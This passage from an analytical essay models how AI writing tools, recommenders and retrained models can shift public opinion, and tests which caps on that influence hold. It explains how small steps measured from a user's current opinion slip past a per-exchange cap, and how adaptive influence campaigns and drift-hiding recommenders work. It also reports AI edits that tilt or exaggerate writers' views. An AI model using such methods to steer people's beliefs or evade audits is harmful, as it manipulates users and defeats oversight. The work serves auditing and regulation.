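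On abortion, average opinion began on the "against" side and stayed there when nobody used the AI. The more people adopted it, the further the average moved towards "in favour". Across topics, the long-run average moved in the direction of Gemma's editing bias, and moved further when that bias was larger. The researchers also varied stubbornness and the share of users who began in favour, while keeping AI adoption at 60%. The long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. It was largest when the two sides were nearly equal in size and the AI favoured the slightly smaller one.

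The factor of 8.9 is the top of a range, and a high factor can still mean a small shift if the one-off bias is tiny. In the linear formula, the factor can't exceed (1 − s)/s, where s is stubbornness, so a factor of 8.9 would require s to be about 0.1 or less. The formula is only a guide here, because Twitter ties often run one way and the fitted curves aren't straight. Some individual opinions in the simulated Twitter network never settled, but the average did. The Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results for the average.

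Lowering adoption reduces the final shift less than proportionally. With adopters spread evenly through the network, s = 0.1 and m = 0.9, cutting adoption from 100% to 60% cuts the average one-off bias by 40% but the final shift by only 26%, because the mean stays further from v, which keeps the remaining edits stronger. In a variant of the simulation, people became less likely to use the AI as their opinions grew more extreme. The long-run average then moved further in the AI's direction, even though that rule can only lower a person's chance of using the AI.

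The 60% figure may be too high. Pangram, an AI detection company, flagged more than 40% of long-form LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated and described LinkedIn as the platform most saturated with AI, TweakTown reported. Other platforms are presumably well below that. LinkedIn's post-improvement button was one of the paper's main examples, but the company has since decided to scrap its AI features for writing posts because they produced low-quality content, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026). Users can still paste in text from a chatbot, which a cap on LinkedIn's own tools wouldn't cover.

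### A cap on each edit

Turned round, the formula gives the largest one-off bias that keeps the mean within D:

B ≤ D · [s + (1 − s)(1 − m)] / (1 − s)

For D = 0.02, this allows a one-off bias of about 0.0042 with s = 0.1 and m = 0.9, and about 0.013 with s = 0.3 and m = 0.8. But real edits aren't linear, so a tool might be unbiased on the posts people write today and biased on the posts they would write once opinions had moved a little.

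A cap on every edit avoids this problem. Suppose that no edit ever changes the opinion a post expresses by more than b. Let d again be the largest gap between anyone's opinions with and without the AI. What Ann hears from a friend then differs by at most d + b from what she would have heard, and she gives all her friends together a weight of 1 − s. So

d(t+1) ≤ (1 − s)·[d(t) + b]

and d never exceeds b(1 − s)/s. The mean therefore stays within D if b is at most D·s/(1 − s). This works on any network, for any level of adoption, and however irregular the edits are. If stubbornness varies, s has to be that of the least stubborn person.

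With D = 0.02 and s = 0.1, the cap is only 0.0022. Llama's edit of the feminist tweet changed the score by more than a hundred times as much, and no classifier described here can measure a change that small in one post. An operator that applied the cap literally would have to turn the tool off for political topics.

### Pushes that share a direction

Capping each edit is so restrictive because it guards against every edit pushing in the same direction. Suppose a tool makes a million edits, each pushing its post by 0.02. If an independent coin flip decides the direction of each push, the average push is typically about 0.02/√1,000,000 = 0.00002 from zero. If all the pushes go the same way, the average is 0.02, a thousand times larger.

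A slight lean is enough to outweigh the randomness. If 51% of the pushes go up and 49% go down, the average push is 0.0004, twenty times what fair coin flips would typically produce.

This suggests a third cap, besides those on each exchange and each user, that limits the average signed push. The operator counts upward pushes as positive and downward ones as negative, and keeps their average within ±c in every round. If people give and receive equal attention and are equally stubborn, the population mean then moves by at most c(1 − s)/s. For D = 0.02 and s = 0.1, c is again 0.0022, but individual edits can be much larger as long as the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel.

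This average is also easier to measure than the effect of a single edit. If the changes from single edits have a standard deviation of 0.2 (an assumed figure), an operator needs a random sample of about 38,000 edits to estimate the average to within 0.002, which a large platform could manage. A larger sample doesn't correct for a biased classifier, so the operator would also need human readers to check the scores.

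A plain average is unsafe if some authors have much larger audiences than others. In the earlier example of a hub with a hundred followers, if a system pushes the hub up by b each round and each follower down by b/100, the average signed push is zero, but the mean opinion still rises by about 4.7b. The operator has to weight each push by the author's network weight, for which the number of readers may be a rough substitute.

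The average signed push also doesn't limit how far apart people move, because a tool that exaggerates both sides equally has an average signed push of zero. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs on political proposals, and had Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT write versions for them. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had written. The writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale in the AI versions.

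The effect on spread could be large. Suppose two equal camps start at 0.4 and 0.6, people listen only to their own camp, and s is 0.1. If the AI exaggerates every post's distance from the midpoint by 5%, the camps end up at about 0.32 and 0.68. The mean stays the same, but the distance between the camps grows by about 80%. This case lies outside the linear model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, in which m is below 1 and edits always pull opinions together. An operator that wants to keep the camps from moving apart still needs a separate limit on exaggeration.

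The evidence is mixed on whether pushes from different companies' tools would cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar biases across model families, perhaps because the models learned from overlapping internet data. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested never distorted readers' impressions significantly in opposite directions. But models can disagree sharply about whom to vote for. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a test in which the research studio Convovo made two models choose candidates in nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. The test used the developer interface, and the consumer apps refused to answer. Opposite pushes of equal size cancel only if they reach equal audiences. If one tool makes 70%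 of the edits and pushes up by 0.02, and its rival makes the rest and pushes down by 0.02, the average push is still 0.008 upward.

### One instruction in Grok's prompt

A single line of text that the company controls can tilt an AI system's responses in the same direction. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions. They gave Grok each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times, then had another model, GPT-5.4, classify the 1,170 claims in Grok's explanations.

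For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position, 10% opposed it and the rest were neutral. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post's position and only 4% opposed it. The researchers estimated that a claim was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38). Grok was also 4 percentage points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one.

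They then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. One requires Grok to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it raised the gap in support by 20 points and the gap in opposition by 5. Without it, neither gap was statistically significant. None of the other three guidelines significantly increased both gaps.

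The guideline doesn't mention abortion, and someone reading it would have had trouble predicting its effect. An operator that wants to limit the average signed push therefore has to repeat the measurement on many topics whenever it changes an instruction. The audit covered only one topic, with posts from 2016. It counted claims but didn't measure how they affected readers, so the 24-point gap can't be entered into the network model as a push of 0.24.

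Instructions can shift a bias more easily than they can remove it. In an earlier version of their paper, Tsirtsis and colleagues write that simple changes to the instructions can easily control the biases, and Gemma's edits became more conservative or more liberal when they instructed it to hold conservative or liberal views. But the original instruction to preserve the author's meaning had not prevented the bias. Röttger and colleagues wrote a longer instruction that explained the problem of exaggeration and asked the model to avoid it, and found no significant improvement. They reduced the exaggeration by 54.6% when they instead generated several versions of each paragraph and chose the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own. However, writers then preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

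### From simulated opinions to real readers

Tsirtsis and colleagues say that measuring the effect on a real network would require a large user study on a platform. They assume in their model that users who adopt the AI publish every edit unchanged and that readers take the edited post as the author's true opinion.

The assumption about writers is more realistic than it may sound. When Röttger and colleagues asked participants to revise the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed it only 23% of the time, mostly in small ways. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases and preferred their own in 16%. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions look more extreme had no reliable effect on their revisions or preferences. People might take more care with a post that their friends and colleagues will see.

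In another of Röttger and colleagues' experiments, nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further toward the paragraph's position, on a 100-point scale, than human ones did. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had distorted the writer's own paragraph most, and was not significant where it had distorted little. The researchers measured agreement right after each paragraph, so the experiment can't show how much of the change would last or how much readers would pass on to their friends.

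## Recommenders that move one user in many small steps

Someone who opens the same app every day sees thousands of items a year. A recommender, which is software that chooses the posts, articles or videos each user sees, picks those items and learns from the user's reactions. An effect too small to detect in one exchange can then become large, even if the user never discusses the topic with anyone. (Worked numbers are again derivations unless a named paper supplies them.)

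### A fifth of the gap, then two thirds

Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, model users who don't talk to each other, so only the recommender can change their opinions. After each item, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the current opinion and the item's position, y:

x(t+1) = s·x(0) + h·x(t) + r·y

The weights s, h and r sum to 1, and s is again the user's stubbornness. In the paper's main example, s is 0.1, h is 0.7 and r is 0.2.

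Suppose Ann starts at 0.3 and the recommender keeps showing her items at 0.9. The first item closes a fifth of the gap and takes her to 0.42. The second takes her to 0.50. In the long run her opinion stops changing, so x(t+1) and x(t) are equal, and solving for the shift gives

x − x(0) = [r / (s + r)] · [y − x(0)]

The fraction is 0.2/0.3, so repetition closes two thirds of the gap and Ann settles at 0.7. After t items, she has moved a fraction 1 − hᵗ of the way from her starting point to 0.7. She is at 0.63 after five items and 0.69 after ten.

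An operator who tested a single item would measure a shift of 0.12 and miss 70% of the eventual shift of 0.4. The final shift is 1/(s + r) ≈ 3.3 times the first. That is less than the factor of 10 for repeated pushes across a network with the same stubbornness, because an item at a fixed position pulls less as Ann gets closer to it.

The recommender in this model repeats whichever item has earned the best reaction so far, and tries a random one at regular intervals. Users react better to items near their current opinion, so repeating an item to Ann improves her reactions to it by moving her opinion closer. Before Ann has seen anything, an item drawn at random from the whole scale has a 90% chance of being closer to her opinion than the item at 0.9. After five showings of that item, the chance is 53%. The recommender receives only her reactions, which don't distinguish a change in her opinion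 from a correct guess about her taste.

Lanzetti and colleagues built on an earlier model from *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019). The earlier model has one user and articles that are either wholly for or wholly against a position. A user in the middle of the opinion scale clicks on half the articles from either side. A user four fifths of the way from the middle to one end clicks on 90% of the articles from that side. A recommender that maximises clicks therefore does better when its users are more extreme, although nobody designed it to make them more extreme. In the simulations, personalised recommendations made opinions more extreme. Both models keep the stock of items fixed, whereas an AI model's output changes when its developer retrains it on users' views.

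### Caps that move with the user

The natural way to test an exchange is to ask people for their opinion before and after it. A cap based on this test limits how far one exchange may move a user from their current opinion. If the cap is 0.02, the first exchange may move Ann's opinion from 0.30 to 0.32, and the next may move it to 0.34. After 20 such exchanges her opinion is at 0.70, and an auditor who checks the log finds that every exchange complied with the cap.

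The same thing happens if the limit applies to the content instead of its effect. Suppose no item may lie more than 0.1 from the user's opinion. If that means her current opinion, the permitted range moves with her, and the recommender can always show her something 0.1 further on. Under the averaging rule, her final shift is 0.1·r/(s + r) if the limit is measured from her original opinion and 0.1·r/s if it is measured from her current one. With r at 0.2, the results are as follows.

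| Items must stay within 0.1 of | Final shift if s = 0.1 | Final shift if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The user's original opinion | 0.067 | 0.1 |
| The user's current opinion | 0.2 | No limit, up to the end of the scale |

Ann's attachment to her original opinion gives her some of the protection that the rule doesn't. Without that attachment, only the first version of the rule protects her.

The cap therefore needs a fixed baseline. If the baseline is reset at the end of each period, a longer period only delays the problem. An operator that may move each user by 0.02 a year, and resets the baseline to each user's current opinion every January, can still move Ann from 0.3 to 0.7 in 20 years. That is slow enough for some purposes and too fast for others, so whoever writes the rule should choose the pace deliberately.

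A cap measured from a fixed baseline, such as Ann's opinion three years ago, would also count changes caused by the news, and nobody can observe what she would think today without the system. An operator can estimate what groups would think without it by withholding personalised recommendations from randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. The operator can't do this for Ann alone. It can only keep a running total of the estimated effects of her exchanges from a fixed date and stop when the total reaches the cap. Small errors in those estimates would also add up if they were mostly in the same direction.

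### People who ignore distant views

In the averaging rule, a distant message moves a person more than a near one. Many researchers think that real people instead disregard views too far from their own, a tendency they call bounded confidence. In the simplest version, a person averages in any opinion within a certain distance and ignores the rest.

Suppose Ann starts at 0.3, ignores anything more than 0.1 away, moves a fifth of the way towards anything nearer, and isn't pulled back to her original opinion. A message fixed at 0.7 doesn't change her opinion, however often she sees it. A message that always stays 0.1 ahead of her moves her by 0.02 each time, so she reaches 0.7 after 20 exchanges. A rule against content more than 0.1 from a user's current opinion would block only the fixed message, which has no effect on her anyway.

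Chen and Zaman (2025), in *Optimizing Influence Campaigns*, study this strategy with control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time. They show that an account trying to persuade one person under bounded confidence does best by posting at the edge of what the person will accept and shifting its posts further as the person's opinion moves. For an account with many followers in a large network, the exact solution is too hard to compute, so they approximate it by choosing each day's message to make the most progress that day, given all the followers' current opinions. They limit the message's change to 0.001 a day so that the account doesn't seem erratic.

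The simulations used two Twitter networks, one from the 2016 US election and one from the 2019 Gilets Jaunes ("yellow vests") protests in France, with 30,000 users sampled from each. Simulated users ignored opinions more than 0.1 from their own. An adaptive account, which could change its message, posted ten times a day for a year to at most 100 followers. It was compared with an account that never changed its message, for instance one that always posted an opinion of 1 when the aim was to raise the mean. The fixed account usually had no effect, because its posts were too far from its followers' opinions. The adaptive account did better whether the aim was to raise the mean, widen the spread of opinions or narrow it. In the election network, it raised the 95th percentile of opinion from 0.85 to 0.95.

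The comparison favours the adaptive account because the simulated users follow exactly the rule its method assumes, while the fixed account chose its followers on the assumption that everyone averages everything they see. A single account also reached users on only part of the opinion scale, and the gain in the election network came from people who were already strongly in favour. Ten accounts with ten followers each shifted a wider range of users.

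For caps, step size matters more than the contest. In these simulations a post can move a follower by at most about 0.0003, which no experiment on a single post could detect. Ten such posts a day would add up to more than the whole scale in a year if nothing else influenced the follower. The limit on the message's own movement is what slows the campaign, and at 0.001 a day the message can still move 0.365 in a year.

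Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, replace the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Their scale runs from −1 to 1, and the recommender wants everybody at 1. Each person's next opinion combines the average opinion of their neighbours with a response to the recommendation. For a person at x who receives the recommendation y, the response is

y · e^(−α(y − x)²)

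where α is sensitivity, meaning how quickly people lose interest as a recommendation gets further from their own view. With α at 4, a recommendation of 0.9 draws a response of 0.9 from someone already there, 0.47 from someone at 0.5, and 0.04 from someone at 0.

In the first case, the recommender sends everyone the same recommendation forever. When α is 4 and the recommendation is below about 0.78, the whole population can settle in agreement only on the recommended opinion. Above 0.78, it can also settle on a second opinion much further from the target of 1, and the starting opinions determine where it ends up. If the recommendation is 0.5, everyone ends at 0.5 from any start. If it is 0.9 and everyone starts at the same opinion, the equation leads to 0.9 from a start above roughly 0.55, but to about 0.05 from a start below that. Recommending 0.9 can therefore leave people much further from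 1 than recommending 0.5.

The recommender does even better if it can tailor the message to each person. Grünter and colleagues derive the recommendation that draws the strongest response at each step. When α is 4, that recommendation is 0.35 for someone whose opinion is at 0, 0.68 for someone at 0.5, and 1 for anyone at 0.875 or above. They prove that repeating this takes the whole population to the target from any starting opinions, and that no other sequence of recommendations gets closer in the same time. If the recommender doesn't know how sensitive people are, it can assume the highest plausible sensitivity. Its recommendations are then more cautious and opinions move more slowly, but the population is still certain to reach the target.

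The low resting point is partly due to a questionable feature of the model. A person who rejects a recommendation has a response near 0, and the model averages that response into their opinion, so rejection pulls people towards the middle of the scale. If they simply ignored the message, their opinion would not change, as in Chen and Zaman's model. But the two papers agree on which strategy is strongest, and that strategy would be hard to catch with a cap measured from current opinion. Both results are theoretical, though Chen and Zaman cite field experiments that support bounded confidence.

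Bounded confidence also breaks the guarantee that a single push of at most b moves nobody by more than b. Suppose Ann's opinion is at 0.30 and her friend Ben's is fixed at 0.405. He is just outside her range, so she ignores him. If an assistant moves her 0.01 toward Ben, he comes within range, and she eventually reaches 0.405. The push of 0.01 has then moved her by 0.105 in total.

### A cap on what each user sees

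Since opinions are hard to measure, an operator might limit exposure instead. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization*, turned such a limit into a working algorithm. They sort content into types, such as articles that lean Republican and articles that lean Democratic, and set a minimum and a maximum share for each type. Let pₐ be the probability that the system shows article a to a given user. Then for every type i, every user and every moment,

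minimumᵢ ≤ sum of pₐ over all articles a of type i ≤ maximumᵢ

If neither party's articles may exceed 75% of a user's feed, at least a quarter of what a Republican sees will lean Democratic. The system may still give Republicans and Democrats very different feeds, and it may personalise freely within each type of article. The limits don't shift with the user's behaviour, so the system can't lead a user past them in small steps.

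The algorithm has to learn what a user likes without breaking the limits along the way. It is a variant of a "bandit" algorithm, so called after slot machines, which balances trying new options against repeating the best one found so far. The faster of the two versions works like this:

1. It keeps the average number of clicks that each article has earned.
2. It computes the mix of articles that would earn the most clicks according to those averages, among all mixes that respect the limits.
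3. It usually draws the next article from that mix. Occasionally, and less often as time goes on, it draws from a fixed mix that gives every article a chance and also respects the limits.
4. It records whether the user clicked and updates the average.

Both mixes stay within the limits, so every draw does too, from the first article. Celis and colleagues prove that the expected number of clicks lost to learning, compared with always using the best permitted mix, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

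The researchers measured how many simulated clicks were lost because of the limits, treating clicks as revenue. In one simulation, the best article earned a click 82% of the time, and the user clicked on articles of the less-liked type 10 percentage points less often than on equally good articles of the other type. Requiring at least 25% of each type lowered the click rate by about 2.5 percentage points, or 3% of the clicks. The loss was small because the user didn't much mind the less-liked type. A second test, based on 21 people's reading of 3,403 news articles in seven subject categories, assumed that a user gets nothing from a category they never read. The algorithm still did much better than a simple random choice within the limits when these were moderate, but only slightly better when they were tightest. The researchers summarize the loss as roughly 5% when the share of a type could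 differ between two users by at most 75 percentage points.

*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) describes a news search engine that some of the same researchers built as a demonstration. It shows an ordinary personalised feed beside a balanced one. Users set the limits with sliders, which start at 20% and 80%. The researchers call how to choose the limits an important open problem.

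Neither paper measures opinions. To get from a limit on exposure to a limit on opinion, an operator needs an assumption about how people respond to what they see, and the rule of Rossi and colleagues supplies one. Put articles against at 0 and articles in favour at 1, and let q be the share in favour. In the long run the user's average opinion differs from the original by

[r / (s + r)] · [q − x(0)]

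With the weights used for Ann, the fraction is again two thirds. If the limits keep q between 25% and 75%, the recommender's choice of feed can change a user's long-run opinion by at most two thirds of 0.5, or a third of the scale. This is a guarantee about opinion, but a loose one. To move each user by no more than 0.02, the recommender would have to keep q within 0.03 of that user's original opinion.

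This also means that no single pair of limits leaves every user's opinion unchanged. A user who starts at 0.9 drifts up to 0.97 if they see only favourable articles, and down to 0.8 if they see the maximum of 75%. Under this rule, only a feed that is 90% favourable keeps that user at 0.9. A legislator may welcome limits that draw people towards the middle, but such limits still influence users if the baseline is what each user thought before.

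Rossi and colleagues' assumption that every headline influences the user, whether or not they click on it, is also fragile. If people ignore distant views, the quarter of the feed that comes from the other side may have no effect on a committed partisan, who would then drift as though the limits didn't exist. The recommender is also free to personalise within a type of article, so it can replace moderate favourable articles with steadily more radical ones while their share stays at 75%. To prevent that, the limits would have to distinguish more types, and someone would have to classify the articles reliably.

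### Stopping when the user has drifted

Users could also apply a limit themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less when they notice they have drifted too far from their original opinion. Each time the distance exceeds a set tolerance, the user divides their probability of clicking by a fixed factor, such as 1.2. Recommendations the user doesn't click on have no direct effect on their opinion. The user always measures drift from their original opinion, so a recommender can't get around the limit by moving them in small steps.

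The researchers prove that if constant clicking would move such a user past the tolerance, the user's probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. A user without friends then returns to their original opinion, but a user with friends doesn't return all the way, because the friends keep clicking. One of the researchers' simulations uses weights of 0.3 on the original opinion, 0.2 on friends' opinions and 0.5 on the recommendation. With those weights, if everyone starts at the same opinion and receives the same recommendation, the friends end up 62.5% of the way to the recommended position. The careful user ends up 25% of the way there, despite having stopped clicking.

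A cap on one person's direct exposure protects that person much better when the same cap applies to their friends. In a simulation with 10,000 users who all followed the policy, opinions ended close to those of a population that never clicked on anything. Opinions still shifted from where they started, but mostly because people influenced each other, which would have happened without the recommender.

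The policy's drawback is that the user eventually loses all the content, including whatever was useful. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh show that it is worthwhile only for people who care enough about keeping their opinion. It also requires people to notice their own drift, which users of a slightly slanted assistant are least likely to do. The platform could watch for drift on their behalf, but it earns money from clicks, so this would work against its own interest.

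Other proposals change the recommender without setting a cap. Rossi and colleagues find that choosing more articles at random reduces both the effect on opinion and the number of clicks. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate a TikTok-style endless feed. Users who started out neutral were more likely to become polarised than those who were already divided. Offering neutral content reduced polarisation when the feed had only a few stances to choose from, and so did promoting items that were popular with everyone. These results describe how spread out opinions are in simulations, and they don't limit how far anyone moves. Promoting popular items also means showing many people the same thing, which could shift the average opinion.

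### When everyone moves and the average doesn't

Small permitted steps can add up to a large shift in opinion, but Lanzetti and colleagues also describe a recommender that changes nearly everyone's opinion while the population as a whole looks the same as before.

In their example, users' opinions and the positions of the recommended items follow the same bell curve. Each user is assigned one item at random and sees its position again and again. If people give no weight to their original opinions, each ends up exactly at the position of their item. The final distribution of opinions is therefore identical to the original one, but the typical (root mean square) change in a person's opinion is 1.4 standard deviations, or 0.14 if the standard deviation is 0.1.

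The distribution stays exactly the same only when people have no attachment to their original opinions. With Ann's weights, the mean doesn't move, but the standard deviation shrinks by a quarter and the typical person moves by 0.94 of the original standard deviation. Lanzetti and colleagues simulated a recommender that keeps exploring. When people gave little weight to their original opinions, the settings that changed individuals most also changed the distribution least. This pattern weakened as that weight increased.

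A cap of 0.02 per user would forbid all of this, while even the strictest possible limit on the mean would allow it. But the cap would sometimes forbid something useful, such as an assistant talking a thousand people out of a false rumour that makes a reactor look dangerous, and another thousand out of one that makes it look safer than it is. The mean may not change at all, but the assistant would have exceeded the cap for all two thousand users.

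A limit on the mean can also miss changes that matter. If a recommender moves voters in a marginal constituency towards one party and equally many voters in a safe constituency towards the other, a seat may change hands even though the national average stays the same. An ordinary opinion poll, which asks a new sample of people each time, would show no change. To detect it, a regulator would have to interview the same people repeatedly and compare them with people the recommender had not influenced.

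## AI retrained on the opinions it has shaped

Developers retrain language models on text and ratings from people whom earlier versions have influenced, so a model changes along with its users, unlike a recommender's fixed stock of articles. An error in one version can spread to the public, enter the training data and reappear in the next version.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, work out when such a loop makes errors die away and when it makes them grow. Their paper is theoretical. (Worked numbers, and results not credited to a paper, are again derivations by elementary algebra.)

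### Two equations

The model tracks two quantities. Society's distortion, e, is how far people's beliefs are from the truth on average, and the AI's distortion, q, is how far its output is from the truth. Bos and Bosi measure both with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero when the two match. From one round to the next, the quantities change as follows:

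e(t+1) = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α · e(t) + (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ) · q(t)

q(t+1) = γ · q(t) + (1 − γ) · e(t)

- δ (checking or forgetting) is the share of distortion that disappears each round because people verify what they hear or forget it.
- μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI. The rest comes from other people.
- α (social amplification) is the factor by which distortion grows as people repeat and reshare it. At 1, they pass it on unchanged.
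- κ is the share of the AI's distortion that a filter removes before the output reaches anyone.
- γ is the weight that retraining leaves on the AI's previous state. The remaining weight goes to new data from society.

In the first equation, e(t) is multiplied by the carry-over, K, and q(t) by the injection, J. If checking is 0.2, the AI's share is 0.3, social amplification is 1.5 and there is no filter, then K is 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.84 and J is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

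Bos and Bosi model each person with a separate equation and prove that the averages are enough to determine whether distortion eventually dies out. A society split into like-minded clusters has the same threshold as a well-mixed one, although local distortions take longer to fade in the clustered society.

### The loop gain

Suppose that the AI's distortion stays at q for a long time. Society's distortion then settles where e = K·e + J·q, which gives

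e = q · J / (1 − K)

In the example, this is 0.24/0.16 = 1.5 times q. If the developer retrains the AI until it matches society, the AI's distortion rises from q to 1.5q, and a second round raises it to 2.25q. This factor of 1.5 is the loop gain, the number by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance on each round.

Distortion dies out if the loop gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The same condition holds when people and the AI learn from each other at the same time, as they do in reality. The loop gain, J/(1 − K), is below 1 exactly when K + J is below 1, the condition Bos and Bosi derive. In the example, K + J is 1.08, so the loop is unstable.

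The condition doesn't depend on the retraining weight γ, so retraining more cautiously slows the growth but doesn't stop it. In the example, distortion eventually grows by 5.6% a round with γ at 0.5 and by 2.8% a round with γ at 0.9.

An unstable loop can also look safe at first. Suppose γ is 0.5, society starts with no distortion, and the AI starts with a distortion of 1. The AI's distortion falls to 0.35 over the first three rounds because it is learning from people who are still mostly right. It then starts to rise and passes 1 again in round 24.

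### Filtering a share, or capping the amount

A filter lowers J. In the example, removing a third of the AI's distortion brings the loop gain down to exactly 1, so the filter has to remove more than a third for distortion to die out. A filter that removes 30% only slows the growth.

Being just above the threshold isn't enough in practice. In the model, retraining adds no new errors, so any loop gain below 1 eventually removes all distortion, but real developers make new mistakes. Suppose each retraining passes society's distortion on to the AI and adds a new error of size f. If the loop gain G is below 1, the AI's unfiltered distortion then settles at f/(1 − G), which is large relative to f when G is close to 1.

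| Share of AI distortion filtered out | Loop gain | Society's long-run distortion with a new error of f at each retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | Grows without limit |
| One third | 1.0 | Grows without limit |
| 40% | 0.9 | 9f |
| Two thirds | 0.5 | f |

Under an absolute cap, the developer releases a version only if its distortion, after any filtering, is at most c. In the example, society's next distortion is then at most 0.84e + 0.24c. If e is at most 1.5c now, it is at most 1.26c + 0.24c = 1.5c in the next round, and the same holds in every later round. To keep society's distortion within 0.03, the developer would set c at 0.02. This works however badly retraining goes, because society's distortion can't push a released version's distortion above c.

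When society is more distorted, the developer may have to filter more heavily to stay within c. But if the cap has held from the start and retraining adds no new errors, the unfiltered model never exceeds 1.5c, so removing a third is always enough. So a filter that removes a third can maintain an absolute cap, even though it leaves the loop on the edge of stability, as long as someone measures each version and strengthens the filter when new errors appear.

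No positive cap works if the carry-over alone reaches 1, which happens in the example when social amplification rises to about 1.79. All of society's old distortion then remains, and each round can add as much as 0.24c more. If the carry-over exceeds 1, existing distortion grows even if the AI is perfectly accurate.

### Where the instability comes from

In the example, the public would be unstable without AI. With μ at zero, the carry-over is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so distortion grows by 20% a round. The AI slows that growth because information from the AI doesn't go through the same social amplification.

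Without a filter, K + J equals (1 − δ) times a weighted average of α and 1. If society is stable without AI, meaning that (1 − δ)α is below 1, then K + J is also below 1, whatever the AI's share. So in this model, retraining alone can't destabilise a stable society.

This undercuts one of Bos and Bosi's policy conclusions, that the required filter becomes stronger as the AI's share grows, provided that society would be stable without AI. Their equations require no filter in that case. Where they do require one, a larger AI share lowers the requirement. In the example, the required filter falls from a third to an eighth when the AI's share rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

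AI can still cause instability if it changes how people behave. Bos and Bosi also model people who choose how much effort to put into checking, and who check less as AI becomes more widespread and less accurate. Suppose that social amplification is 1.2 and checking is 0.2. Without AI, society carries over 0.96 of its distortion and is stable. If AI then supplies 30% of people's information and checking falls to 0.1, K + J rises to 1.026 and distortion grows. AI that ranks posts by how much reaction they provoke could also cause instability by raising α.

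### When guarantees about parts add up

Engineers can analyze such loops with the small-gain theorem. It gives them a guarantee about a whole machine or power network based on how each part behaves on its own. In *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005) prove a version for any finite number of parts.

The theorem assumes that, in the long run, each part's deviation from normal is at most some multiple of the other parts' deviations, plus an allowance for outside disturbances. These multiples are called gains. If the gains are small enough that a disturbance shrinks as it circulates among the parts, the deviation of the whole system is also bounded, with a bound that depends on the size of the outside disturbances.

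For two parts, the condition is that the product of the two gains is below 1. Suppose that an AI system's pushes would move younger voters by at most u if older voters didn't react, and older voters by at most u if younger voters didn't react. Suppose also that younger voters pick up at most half of any shift among older voters, and older voters at most 0.8 of any shift among younger ones. The product is 0.4. If Y and O are the largest possible shifts among younger and older voters, then

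Y = u + 0.5·O and O = u + 0.8·Y

so Y is 2.5u and O is 3u. If the groups are equally large, the mean moves by at most 2.75u, and a limit of 0.02 on the mean allows a u of about 0.007. If the gains were 0.8 and 1.25, their product would be 1 and there would be no bound.

With three or more groups, checking each loop separately isn't enough. Suppose that each of three groups picks up 0.6 of the shift in each of the other two. A loop between two groups has a gain of 0.36, and a loop through all three has a gain of 0.216, both below 1. But each group hears from two others at once, so a shift of 1 everywhere produces a shift of 1.2 everywhere in the next round. The correct test therefore uses the whole table of gains. When the gains don't depend on the size of the shift, Dashkovskiy and colleagues require the table's spectral radius to be below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which repeated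 circulation multiplies a disturbance in the long run. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) extends this condition to infinitely many parts, so a large population doesn't in itself prevent its use.

If gains vary with the size of the shift, the loop also needs a safety margin. Dashkovskiy and colleagues give an example in which the loop gain is always below 1 but approaches 1 as deviations grow. Two parts that are each stable alone can then stay arbitrarily far from normal with almost no outside push.

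Computer scientists approach the same problem through assume-guarantee reasoning. Each part gets a contract, which specifies what the part guarantees as long as its inputs meet certain assumptions. In the example with an absolute cap, the contracts might be:

- The developer guarantees that the next version's distortion will be at most c, assuming that society's has never exceeded 1.5c.
- Society's distortion stays at or below 1.5c, assuming that the AI's has never exceeded c.

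Each contract relies on the other, and such circular arguments can fail. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) shows this with a component whose output rises at a rate equal to the square root of its input. The component meets a contract promising that its output, if it starts at zero, stays there as long as its input is zero. But if an engineer connects the output to the input, the output can also grow as t²/4 without the component ever breaking its contract.

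Saoud and colleagues prove that contracts can be combined without extra conditions when there are no loops. With loops, they can still be combined, under some technical conditions, if one part in each loop keeps its guarantee slightly longer than its assumption has held. A time delay can achieve this. AI developers who release models in versions have such a delay, because they can measure society's distortion and test a new model before release. If both distortions start within their limits, neither can then be the first to exceed its limit.

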